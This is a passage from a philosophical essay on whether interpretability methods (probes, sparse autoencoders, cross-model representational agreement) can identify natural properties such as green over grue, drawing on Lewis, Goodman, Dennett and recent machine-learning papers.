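If dates replaced positions, the first control would show whether the activations encode when someone took a photograph, and the second would show whether a probe for grue used anything besides the date. Some models do encode time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) mentions that Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to predict temporal information from a language model's activations. But a model could encode the date of an event that a text describes without encoding the date on which someone observed an emerald.

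### Learned dictionaries

A probe can test only properties that someone has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each direction dᵢ is a dictionary entry, and zᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training reduces reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero for any given input. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it, which might all be about sport, for example.

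It would be convenient if natural properties had entries of their own and gerrymandered ones did not. But someone has to choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one needs fewer active entries to reconstruct each input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given level of accuracy. If an input activates L₀ entries out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the description takes at most about

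L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits. The log₂ D term is the cost of saying which entry is active. They compare three ways of encoding the activations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using 7 bits for each number.

| Encoding | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257^128 | About 2,006 |

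Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last encoding, but this appears to come from multiplying the formula's two terms instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description either way. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction is only approximate and the table leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 entries with 768 numbers each takes about 134 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so it takes about 34,000 tokens to offset the size of the dictionary.

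In a test on handwritten digits, the shortest description came from a dictionary whose entries looked like pen strokes. Dictionaries that activated more entries per image contained small fragments, and those that activated fewer contained whole digits. This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits.

The criterion also determines when a combination of two properties should have its own entry. Suppose that A and B each occur in 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "both", "only A" and "only B". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, because it uses one entry instead of two when both properties occur. But if A and B are independent, recording which entries are active takes about 0.95 bits per input with three entries and 0.94 with two, so the combination should not have its own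 entry. If they occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, three entries take 0.68 bits and two still take 0.94. By this criterion, if needless suffering and callousness nearly always appeared together in a model's training text, their combination would get its own entry, although a ranking by definitional length would count against it.

Compression alone also doesn't guarantee that the entries mean anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a zip file does not generally give us more understanding than the original. For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that we can understand each entry on its own.

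### Different sizes and different seeds

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries. They counted two entries as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

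Larger dictionaries also combine properties that smaller ones keep apart. The researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one dictionary. The new autoencoder broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also imagine a case with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

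The same thing could happen with colours and dates. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for each of our four groups of photographs. Green is then the sum of "green before t" and "green after t", while grue is the sum of "green before t" and "blue after t". Each takes two entries, so counting entries does not favour green. A smaller dictionary for the same model might have a single entry for green and none for grue. Whether green ranks as simpler than grue would then depend on the dictionary size we chose.

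Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. With two seeds, the dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of about 32,000 entries on the much smaller Pythia 160M. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

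Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partly reassuring explanation. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on GPT-2 and found that 52.2 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while 9.8 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They used a different model and a looser test for a match than Paulo and Belrose, so the figures are not directly comparable. Removing unstable entries did little harm to the reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions, and these entries often responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8 per cent of entries were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

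The unstable entries differed from one dictionary to the next, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space. A flat sheet shows how this can happen. We can draw two axes on it at any angle and still specify every point, so different seeds may lead to different axes on the same sheet. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data by placing 20 features in a shared two-dimensional plane. Sparse autoencoders found the plane but did not reliably recover the 20 features. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable entry in real models.

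A detector could ignore unstable entries, which would guard against some false positives. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, hardly any stable entries remained, although automatic methods still found plausible interpretations for many entries. But stable entries were also active more than twice as often as unstable ones (on 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18), so selecting for stability may favour common properties over rare ones, regardless of naturalness. Other training methods give more stable dictionaries. An older one produced 81 per cent stable entries and 0.3 per cent unstable, but its reconstructions were worse.

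### Changing the coordinates

Probes and dictionaries share a more general difficulty. We can stretch, rotate or shift the space a model's activations occupy without changing any of the model's outputs, as long as the change is reversible and the next layer undoes it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until we say which of these changes count as mere redescriptions. Mathematicians call such a collection of reversible changes a group.

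Suppose a model encodes two properties along separate axes, each with a value of 1 or −1. A probe for either property needs a weight of 1 on the relevant axis. Probes often carry a penalty equal to the sum of their squared weights, which is 1 for both properties. Now multiply the first axis by 10 and divide the second by 10. To make the same predictions as before, the probes need weights of 0.1 and 10, with penalties of 0.01 and 100. The first property now looks ten thousand times simpler than the second, although the activations contain exactly the same information as before. A probe without a penalty can show a similar bias, because ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights learns more quickly from the stretched axis. The online code would then give the first property a shorter total codelength.

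The stretch also affects sparse autoencoders, because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. Errors along the first axis now count a hundred times as much, and errors along the second a hundredth as much, so training will tend to produce a dictionary that describes the first property more accurately. Yao and colleagues show that penalised probes and this reconstruction loss stay the same only under changes that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts.

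In some parts of a model, we can make such a stretch without changing any output. A transformer's attention compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the products stay the same. So if one property looks simpler than another only because of lengths or angles among the queries, the difference reflects one way of writing down the model, not the function it computes. This change doesn't affect the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer, where researchers usually train probes and sparse autoencoders.

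One could object that training produces one set of parameters, so the lengths and angles in it are facts about the model we actually have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers need to show that the same geometry appears across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

Some differences between properties survive every stretch, rotation and shift. These changes keep straight lines straight, so if a linear probe can separate green things from blue ones before the change, one can do so afterwards. If a model encodes colour and date in separate directions, no such change will let a linear probe pick out the grue things from those two directions. Only a non-linear change could do that, such as one that replaced colour with grue. A detector is therefore more reliable when it finds that one property is linearly readable and another is not than when it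 finds a difference of a few bits between two readable properties.

### From the model to the property

Suppose we probe one layer of a language model on descriptions of 1,000 acts, including many that involve needless suffering without callousness, or the reverse. If the labels for suffering take 190 bits to encode and those for callousness take 300, the probe learned suffering from fewer examples, given that layer and those descriptions. This doesn't show that the model uses either property. To find out, we could alter the relevant activations and measure the effect on the model's output, much as Gerasimov and colleagues did when they removed dictionary entries.

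We would also need to know how much of the difference comes from training. Voita and Titov made a version of ELMo with random weights everywhere above the lowest layer. Sending one set of part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits using the lowest layer and 192 using the trained layer above it, a reduction of 270. With the random version of that upper layer it took 294, which is more than 60 per cent of the same reduction. Much of the improvement apparently comes from information about neighbouring words, which random weights can carry. To compare suffering with callousness, we would therefore need to measure how many bits each takes in an untrained version of the model as well.

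If the difference does come from training, it may still reflect the habits of the people who wrote the training text. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recalls Goodman's pessimistic conclusion that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps through historical accident. Entrenchment can't fully explain what models encode, because networks also detect some features that people can't make sense of, including those that make them vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes). But it could easily explain a preference for green over grue.

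For colours, we could reduce this influence by training models on light measurements without human labels and by making the candidates equally common. It is harder to see how to do this for cruelty, because a written description of an act already reflects someone's view of which details matter.

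## Agreement between independently trained models

A feature that turns up in one model may be an accident of its starting weights or training examples. If it also turns up in many models that different people built in different ways, accident is a poor explanation, and naturalness may be a better one. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola put forward in a 2024 paper of that name. They hold that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, despite differences in design, data and training objective. They expect this even of models that take different kinds of input, such as images and text.

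Huh and colleagues also explain what the models should have in common. They picture the world as a series of events that cameras and texts record. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur near each other. In an idealised case, the inner product of such a model's activations for observations a and b comes to equal

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose cows and grass each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 5 per cent. They then occur together five times as often as they would by chance, whether someone photographs the scenes or describes them. If pictures and words record the same events one for one, an ideal vision model and an ideal language model end up with the same table of similarities.

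The numbers in that table come from frequencies in the recorded events. Photographers and writers choose what to record, so even perfect convergence in this sense could be convergence on the world as people document it.

### Two measures of agreement

To test the hypothesis, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. One measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, we list the k other inputs whose activations are closest to it in model A, make the same list for model B, and calculate what share of the entries the two lists have in common. The score is the average share:

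(1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average. Huh and colleagues used lists of 10 and a set of 1,024 images with captions, so the chance level was about 0.01. Scores rose with the ability of the language model, but the highest was only about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

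Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses degrees of similarity instead of lists. We subtract each model's average activations and then calculate the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives an n × n table K_A for model A and another, K_B, for model B. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a model's activations changes neither measure, but stretching one axis more than another can change both.

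Four photographs illustrate how CKA treats green and grue. They show a green thing and a blue thing before the cut-off date t, and one of each after it. Each model encodes a property as 1 or −1 on its own axis.

| One model encodes | The other encodes | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 1 |
| Colour | Colour and date | 0.71 |
| Colour and date | Grue and date | 0.5 |
| Colour | Grue | 0 |

If all the photographs come from before t, every score in the table is 1, so we also need photographs from after t, as with probes.

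CKA can also be high for unrelated models. If two models' activations are independent random noise, with d activations for each of n inputs, their CKA averages about d/(n + d). This is 0.5 when d equals n, and 0.89 when d is eight times n. Larger models usually have more activations in each layer, so their CKA could rise with size even if they had learned nothing in common.

### What remains after calibration

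In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) try to remove this bias and a second one that comes from model depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will look high even if all of them are due to chance.

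Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the highest score. Let c be the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. An observed score s then becomes

s_cal = max{(s − c)/(1 − c), 0}

so that anything at or below c counts as zero and perfect agreement still counts as 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired models' representations became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Comparisons between video and language models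 gave a similar result, although the trend was clear only for the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the search over layers may have made the CKA trend disappear. If a language model's raw score rises from 0.60 to 0.62 as it grows, while c rises from 0.40 to 0.48, the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.27. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of each model alone. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through each model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction.

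They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because a result that reverses with the choice of layers can't support either side. The question also matters less to the original hypothesis than one might think. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

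*Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study, reports that the overlap between models' lists of nearest neighbours collapsed on larger sets of inputs unless the lists grew in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent or so of 1,024 inputs, but only the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale, and in their own tests the overlap stayed nearly stable when the lists covered a fixed percentage of the inputs. Two models may thus both group photographs of dogs together but differ on which ten dogs are most alike. Coarse agreement may be enough for a detector, since properties like being green or being cruel have many instances.

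You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in scale, but it also depends on numerical similarities, which neighbour lists ignore. To separate the two differences, they linked all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins everything together. Agreement about which links belong to the tree remained after calibration and generally grew with the models' capacity. Agreement weakened when they also required the linked inputs to be about equally far apart in both models. To impose this requirement, they gave each shared link a weight of

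exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the link's normalised lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1. When τ is 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, it is about 0.00007. Models could fail the stricter tests even if their distances were quite similar.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree provides much information about global structure. It includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that two models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. The best-supported finding is still that capable vision and language models agree much more than chance about which inputs are close to each other, although most of their nearest neighbours differ.

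### Agreement that does not come from learning

Agreement well above chance can arise without training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and also tested the same designs with random weights.

| Average agreement | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
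| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang did not calibrate CKA against shuffled inputs, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. But neighbour overlap also fell, and its chance level here is below 0.01 whatever the width of the models. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar. An untrained transformer can do little more than mix the words it receives, so it may preserve surface features, such as a text's length or last word, that other untrained transformers would also preserve.

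Some of what trained models share could still come from training. Two models might represent length similarly before training and subject matter similarly afterwards, and an overall similarity score would not reveal the change. A detector based on agreement therefore also needs to measure how well untrained models agree on each candidate property.

Models may also agree because they fail in the same way. Average CKA was higher on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.897 versus 0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention over the whole text, which makes their activations more alike. High agreement on a class of inputs is therefore not a sign that the models understand those inputs.

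Agreement also depends on frequency. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results fit noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times as much noise. If the same holds for properties, a detector based on agreement will favour common ones, just as detectors based on learning speed do.

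Bangachev and colleagues also propose a reason why models share neighbours but not distances. They treat the activations for an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the object has, plus noise. The attributes are the same across models, but their weights and directions differ. Two objects with many attributes in common will therefore be close in any good model, though the exact distance will vary. In support, they report that sparse autoencoder features often agree more between vision and language models than the original activations do. This is encouraging for a detector, which has to compare properties rather than whole representations. But sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can differ in many of their features, so it is not yet clear which attributes the models share.

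### Translation and models of matter

If two models organise their inputs in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's activations into the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a system, vec2vec, that does this for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. Vec2vec learned to translate between two models' embeddings without any examples of the same text embedded by both. Its translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the embeddings that the second model actually produced.

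Translation between two models' spaces works only if the spaces have a good deal of structure in common. But the models had all learned from human writing, much of it presumably similar, which may explain the shared structure. Translation also preserves whatever the two models share, whether or not it is natural. If both had a direction for grue, a good translation would preserve it.

Models of matter depend less on human description. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Some take molecules as strings of characters, others take them as graphs or three-dimensional arrangements of atoms, and others take proteins. Despite these differences, the models represented many chemical systems similarly, and those that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became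 more accurate.

This is better evidence for shared structure in the world than agreement about captions, because a molecule's energy does not depend on how people choose to describe it. Human choices still affect the training data, however. Many such models learn from energies that chemists computed with similar approximations, so the models could agree because they learned the same errors. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that on structures very unlike the training examples, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that contained little information. Models can therefore agree about things that none of them represents well, as with the hard problems in Usama and Chang's study.

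### From agreement to naturalness

CKA and neighbour overlap score whole representations, but a detector has to rank properties. To rank them, we could collect pairs of inputs that many models treat as neighbours and count how often both members of a pair have a property or both lack it. Suppose the models sort photographs by colour and ignore the date, and that the four combinations of colour (green or blue) and date (before or after the cutoff) are equally common. Neighbours will then nearly always match in whether they are green, but only about half the time in whether they are grue. For "cruel", we could use descriptions of acts and count how often neighbours match in whether they involve needless suffering and in whether they involve callousness.

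This method relies on Lewis's idea that sharing natural properties makes things similar, but it fits that idea imperfectly because a property and its negation always get the same score. Using the method also requires some reason to think that similarity in the models reflects similarity in the world.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument, which Putnam made famous in the 1970s. The original argument is that our best scientific theories predict new observations so successfully that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. We should therefore believe that they are approximately true, and that the things they describe, such as electrons, are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks, which, like theories, condense a mass of data and predict new cases. They argue that a network's success would also be a miracle if its representations did not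 at least roughly correspond to things in the world. They suggest that this could explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because more accurate networks would become more alike as they approached the true structure of the process that generates the data.

The argument gives us some reason to think that successful models contain information about the world, but not that they express it in one vocabulary rather than another. A model that encodes grue and date has the same information as one that encodes green and date, and with suitable later layers it can make the same predictions, so its success would be no more miraculous. Sider's schmass poses the same problem for physical theories.

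Agreement may not fill this gap, even though it would be odd for so many models to arrive at the same vocabulary by chance. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that agreement does not even determine what the models represent. They draw on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose that dogs cause a certain internal state, and so do horses in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, but its causes fit "dog, or horse in poor light" just as well. Finding the same pattern of causes in a second model does not help, because both interpretations fit that model too. Similarly, if a state fires for green things observed before t, it could represent either green or grue.

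Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system uses the state for. Usama and Chang's results show why this use needs checking. They trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. The probes were 66 per cent accurate on other models, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they removed the relevant information from the activations, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers changed. Models can share information that they hardly use, although the probes' small advantage over guessing makes this a weak example.

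### Other common causes

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, says that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different architectures to converge. Convergence is good evidence for such discovery only if we would not expect it otherwise. There are at least four other things that could produce it:

- **Data.** Models often learn from the same web pages and photographs, and separate collections may still reflect the same human habits.
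- **Architecture.** Most of the language models in these comparisons are transformers, and untrained transformers already agree.
- **Objectives.** Models that learn to do the same task need the same information. Bangachev and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar objectives led to greater agreement.
- **Human labels.** Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did.

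Usama and Chang also cite experiments by Li and colleagues, who found that overlap in datasets and tasks causes models to become more similar.

We can use a likelihood ratio to see how much this matters. Suppose ten models all favour needless suffering over callousness by some measure, and each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so if needless suffering is the more natural property and a 45 per cent chance if it isn't. Each model's result is then twice as likely if needless suffering is more natural than if it isn't. If the models are independent, the ten results together are 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

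Now let r be the probability that something in the shared training text makes all ten models favour needless suffering, whichever property is more natural. The ratio becomes

[r + (1 − r) × 0.9^10] / [r + (1 − r) × 0.45^10]

The last column of the table shows how confident we should be that needless suffering is more natural, assuming we began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely.

| r | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
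|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 34 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 57% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that even a small chance of a common cause removes most of the evidence. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't restore it. If r is 0.1 and twenty models agree instead of ten, the ratio falls to 2.1, because unanimous agreement among so many imperfect models is more likely to come from the shared text.

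The shared text may itself be evidence. People may write more about needless suffering because it is the more natural property, in which case r would differ between the two hypotheses. But the models' agreement would then reflect what people had already noticed. Agreement among ten models trained on our writing would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and we would still need to know how reliably people notice natural properties.

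Experiments could separate these explanations by varying the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train models on records from unrelated sources, with the candidate properties equally common in each | Models from different sources disagree |
| Architecture | Compare untrained models, and very different designs trained on the same data | Untrained models already favour the same property, or only similar designs agree |
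| Objective | Train one design on the same data to classify, to fill in missing parts and to match related inputs | Models agree only if they share an objective |
| Human labels | Train models on instrument readings without captions or categories | Models without labels disagree with those that have them |

We would have to train models on every combination of factors, not just change one factor at a time. If shared data and a shared objective can each produce agreement, the models will still agree when we change only one of them. Training every combination is expensive for large models but feasible for small ones.

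Simulated worlds would allow a more direct test. Researchers could build one in which everything green turns blue at time t and everything blue turns green, then train many different models on recordings from before and after the change. Grue would be more useful than green for predicting what things look like later. If the models agreed on grue, the regularities of the simulated world would explain their agreement. If they still agreed on green, the cause would probably be the colour sensors or the design of the networks.

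Existing models are also a narrow sample of the possible thinkers that matter for ease of reference in Dorr and Hawthorne's sense. Humans built all the models in these studies within the past few years. We can learn little from their agreement about what very different learners would find easy to pick out, unless the experiments deliberately vary the things that people tend to keep the same.

### Useful features that people do not notice

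Adversarial examples are the hardest case for a detector based on agreement. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks make these mistakes because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice.

They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. Suppose y is 1 for photographs of dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to every image. A dog's overall shape is presumably robust, since slight changes to each pixel can't erase it. A faint texture may predict "dog" just as well in ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse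 it with changes too small to see.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes and chose a random target class for each. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph labelled "ship" might still look like a dog to a person. The researchers trained a new network only on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

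In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would get ordinary photographs wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of them correctly, so it must have learned largely from the faint alterations, whose patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

These features also transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the altered photographs were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network. Separately trained networks had apparently learned some of the same features. The features predict new cases and many models share them, so the no-miracles argument seems to apply. People have no words for them, so entrenchment in our language can't explain the agreement. Either networks have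 learned natural properties that we miss, or prediction and agreement together are not enough for naturalness.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* whether the features are real properties that only an alien kind of perception could detect, or artefacts of deep learning. An artefact, in his sense, can be useful for prediction. Lens flare in a photograph is a good sign that a bright light was near the edge of the frame, even though the scene contained no glowing discs. Buckner thinks we need a theory of the artefacts that networks produce before we can decide which of the networks' features belong in science.

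For Lewis, a lens-flare pattern is a real property of photographs, but probably not a very natural one. Its definition would have to describe the lens as well as the light, so it would probably be long. If the unnoticed features depend in a similar way on the details of cameras and networks, they would probably not be very natural either, even if they predict well.

Later work suggests that adversarial examples do not all have the same explanation. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that one can construct adversarial examples that fool one network but neither transfer to others nor teach a new network anything useful, so some are just faults in a particular model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) examined the features that do transfer. These features were useful to networks trained to classify images, but much less so to networks trained in other ways,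 such as by filling in missing parts of an image or matching different views of it. Li and colleagues call them shortcuts that belong to one way of training. Ordinary and robust features kept more of their usefulness when the training objective changed.

We would expect this result if a shared objective explained much of the agreement. The models had different architectures but had all learned the same task, so their agreement was less independent as evidence than it had seemed. A detector that also compared models with different objectives would have given these features a lower score.

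People may also have some sensitivity to the features. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph, each adversarially altered to push networks towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a member of one of those classes. People agreed with the networks slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The result gives some support to the view that a few of the features are real properties we usually overlook, but it does not show that they are natural. A pattern could be common in photographs, and influence both people and networks, but still need a very long definition in physical terms.

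Varying the objective can't expose every artefact. Lens flare is in the photographs, so it would be useful to a network that fills in their missing parts as well as to one that classifies them. To find out whether a feature comes from the camera, we would have to record the same scenes with a different kind of instrument and see whether models trained on those recordings still encode it.

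## Natural properties above the level of physics

Models readily learn to recognise trees, dogs and storms, although the definitions of these things in physical terms, if they exist, are probably extremely long. So either learned simplicity differs from naturalness for most of what models learn, or some properties far above the level of physics are highly natural in a sense that length of definition doesn't measure.

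### Two conceptions of sparse properties

Philosophers call the privileged minority of properties "sparse", in contrast to the abundant ones that include grue. Jonathan Schaffer's *Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties* (2004) distinguishes two views about which properties are sparse. On the fundamental conception, sparse properties all belong to fundamental physics, so charge is sparse but temperature is not. On the scientific conception, they come from every level of science, including chemistry, biology and psychology.

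Schaffer prefers the scientific conception. Lewis wanted sparse properties to make things similar, to give them their causal powers, and to describe the world completely without redundancy. Only fundamental properties can provide such a description, since a list that includes both the motions of a gas's molecules and its temperature is redundant. But two frogs resemble each other in ways that two random heaps of the same particles do not, and being a frog seems to explain much of what a frog does. If we want sparse properties to account for similarity and causal powers, we have reason to include some from higher levels. The fundamental conception also implies that there are no sparse properties at all if matter has no lowest level.

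This view is close to Williams's macronaturalism. Unlike macronaturalism, however, it does not require us to suppose that two physically identical animals could differ biologically, because a property can be sparse on the scientific conception without being fundamental. The view does give up Lewis's way of ranking properties, since a property can be highly natural however long its physical definition is. We therefore need another test of which higher-level properties qualify. Deferring to the sciences gives only a rough test. Temperature has a secure place in thermodynamics, but being a tree is a weaker candidate, because tall woody plants evolved many times from different ancestors.

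### Real patterns

Compression offers a test that does not refer to physics. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He wanted to explain in what sense beliefs exist, but started with a simpler case, frames of 900 black and white dots. Each frame was made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones to form five black bars, and he then added different amounts of noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, so a frame contains a real pattern if it can be described in fewer.

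This is the two-part code again, with a rule and a list of exceptions. If the rule for the bars takes 50 bits to state, the totals are roughly as follows.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80 | 130 |
| 225 | 735 | 785 |
| 450 | 905 | 955 |

The bars are real in the first two frames. In the third, the description is longer than the frame, so the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed them.

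Higher-level objects pass the same test. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. The rule doesn't refer to motion, but a group of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find a lone glider after 400 steps, we can move it 100 cells along its diagonal instead of applying the rule to the whole grid 400 times. We can also build a computer out of gliders and other such objects and program it to play chess. Predicting its next move by thinking about chess is far quicker than following, as Dennett puts it, a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. A definition of "chess computer" in terms of cells would be enormous, but the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion because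 using it saves us so much computation.

However, the criterion admits too many properties to pick out the natural ones. It cannot separate green from grue before t. Dennett blocks the easiest trick, which is to give a frame a name and send only the name. A general system needs a name for every possible frame, and there are 2^900 of them, so the average name is about as long as the frame. But a system could still have a one-bit name for one particular frame, like the machine that had a million coin tosses built in. Manolo Martínez and a co-author later derived a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, so theirs also depends on a choice of machine.

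Two people may also find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both make money betting on the next dot. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the right one, and that the choice can depend on how much harm errors do and how much work the calculations take. James McAllister raises a related problem for science generally. Data exhibit many patterns, and we need some way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. A follower of Lewis needs a way to choose between patterns that does not depend on what Jones and Brown are trying to do.

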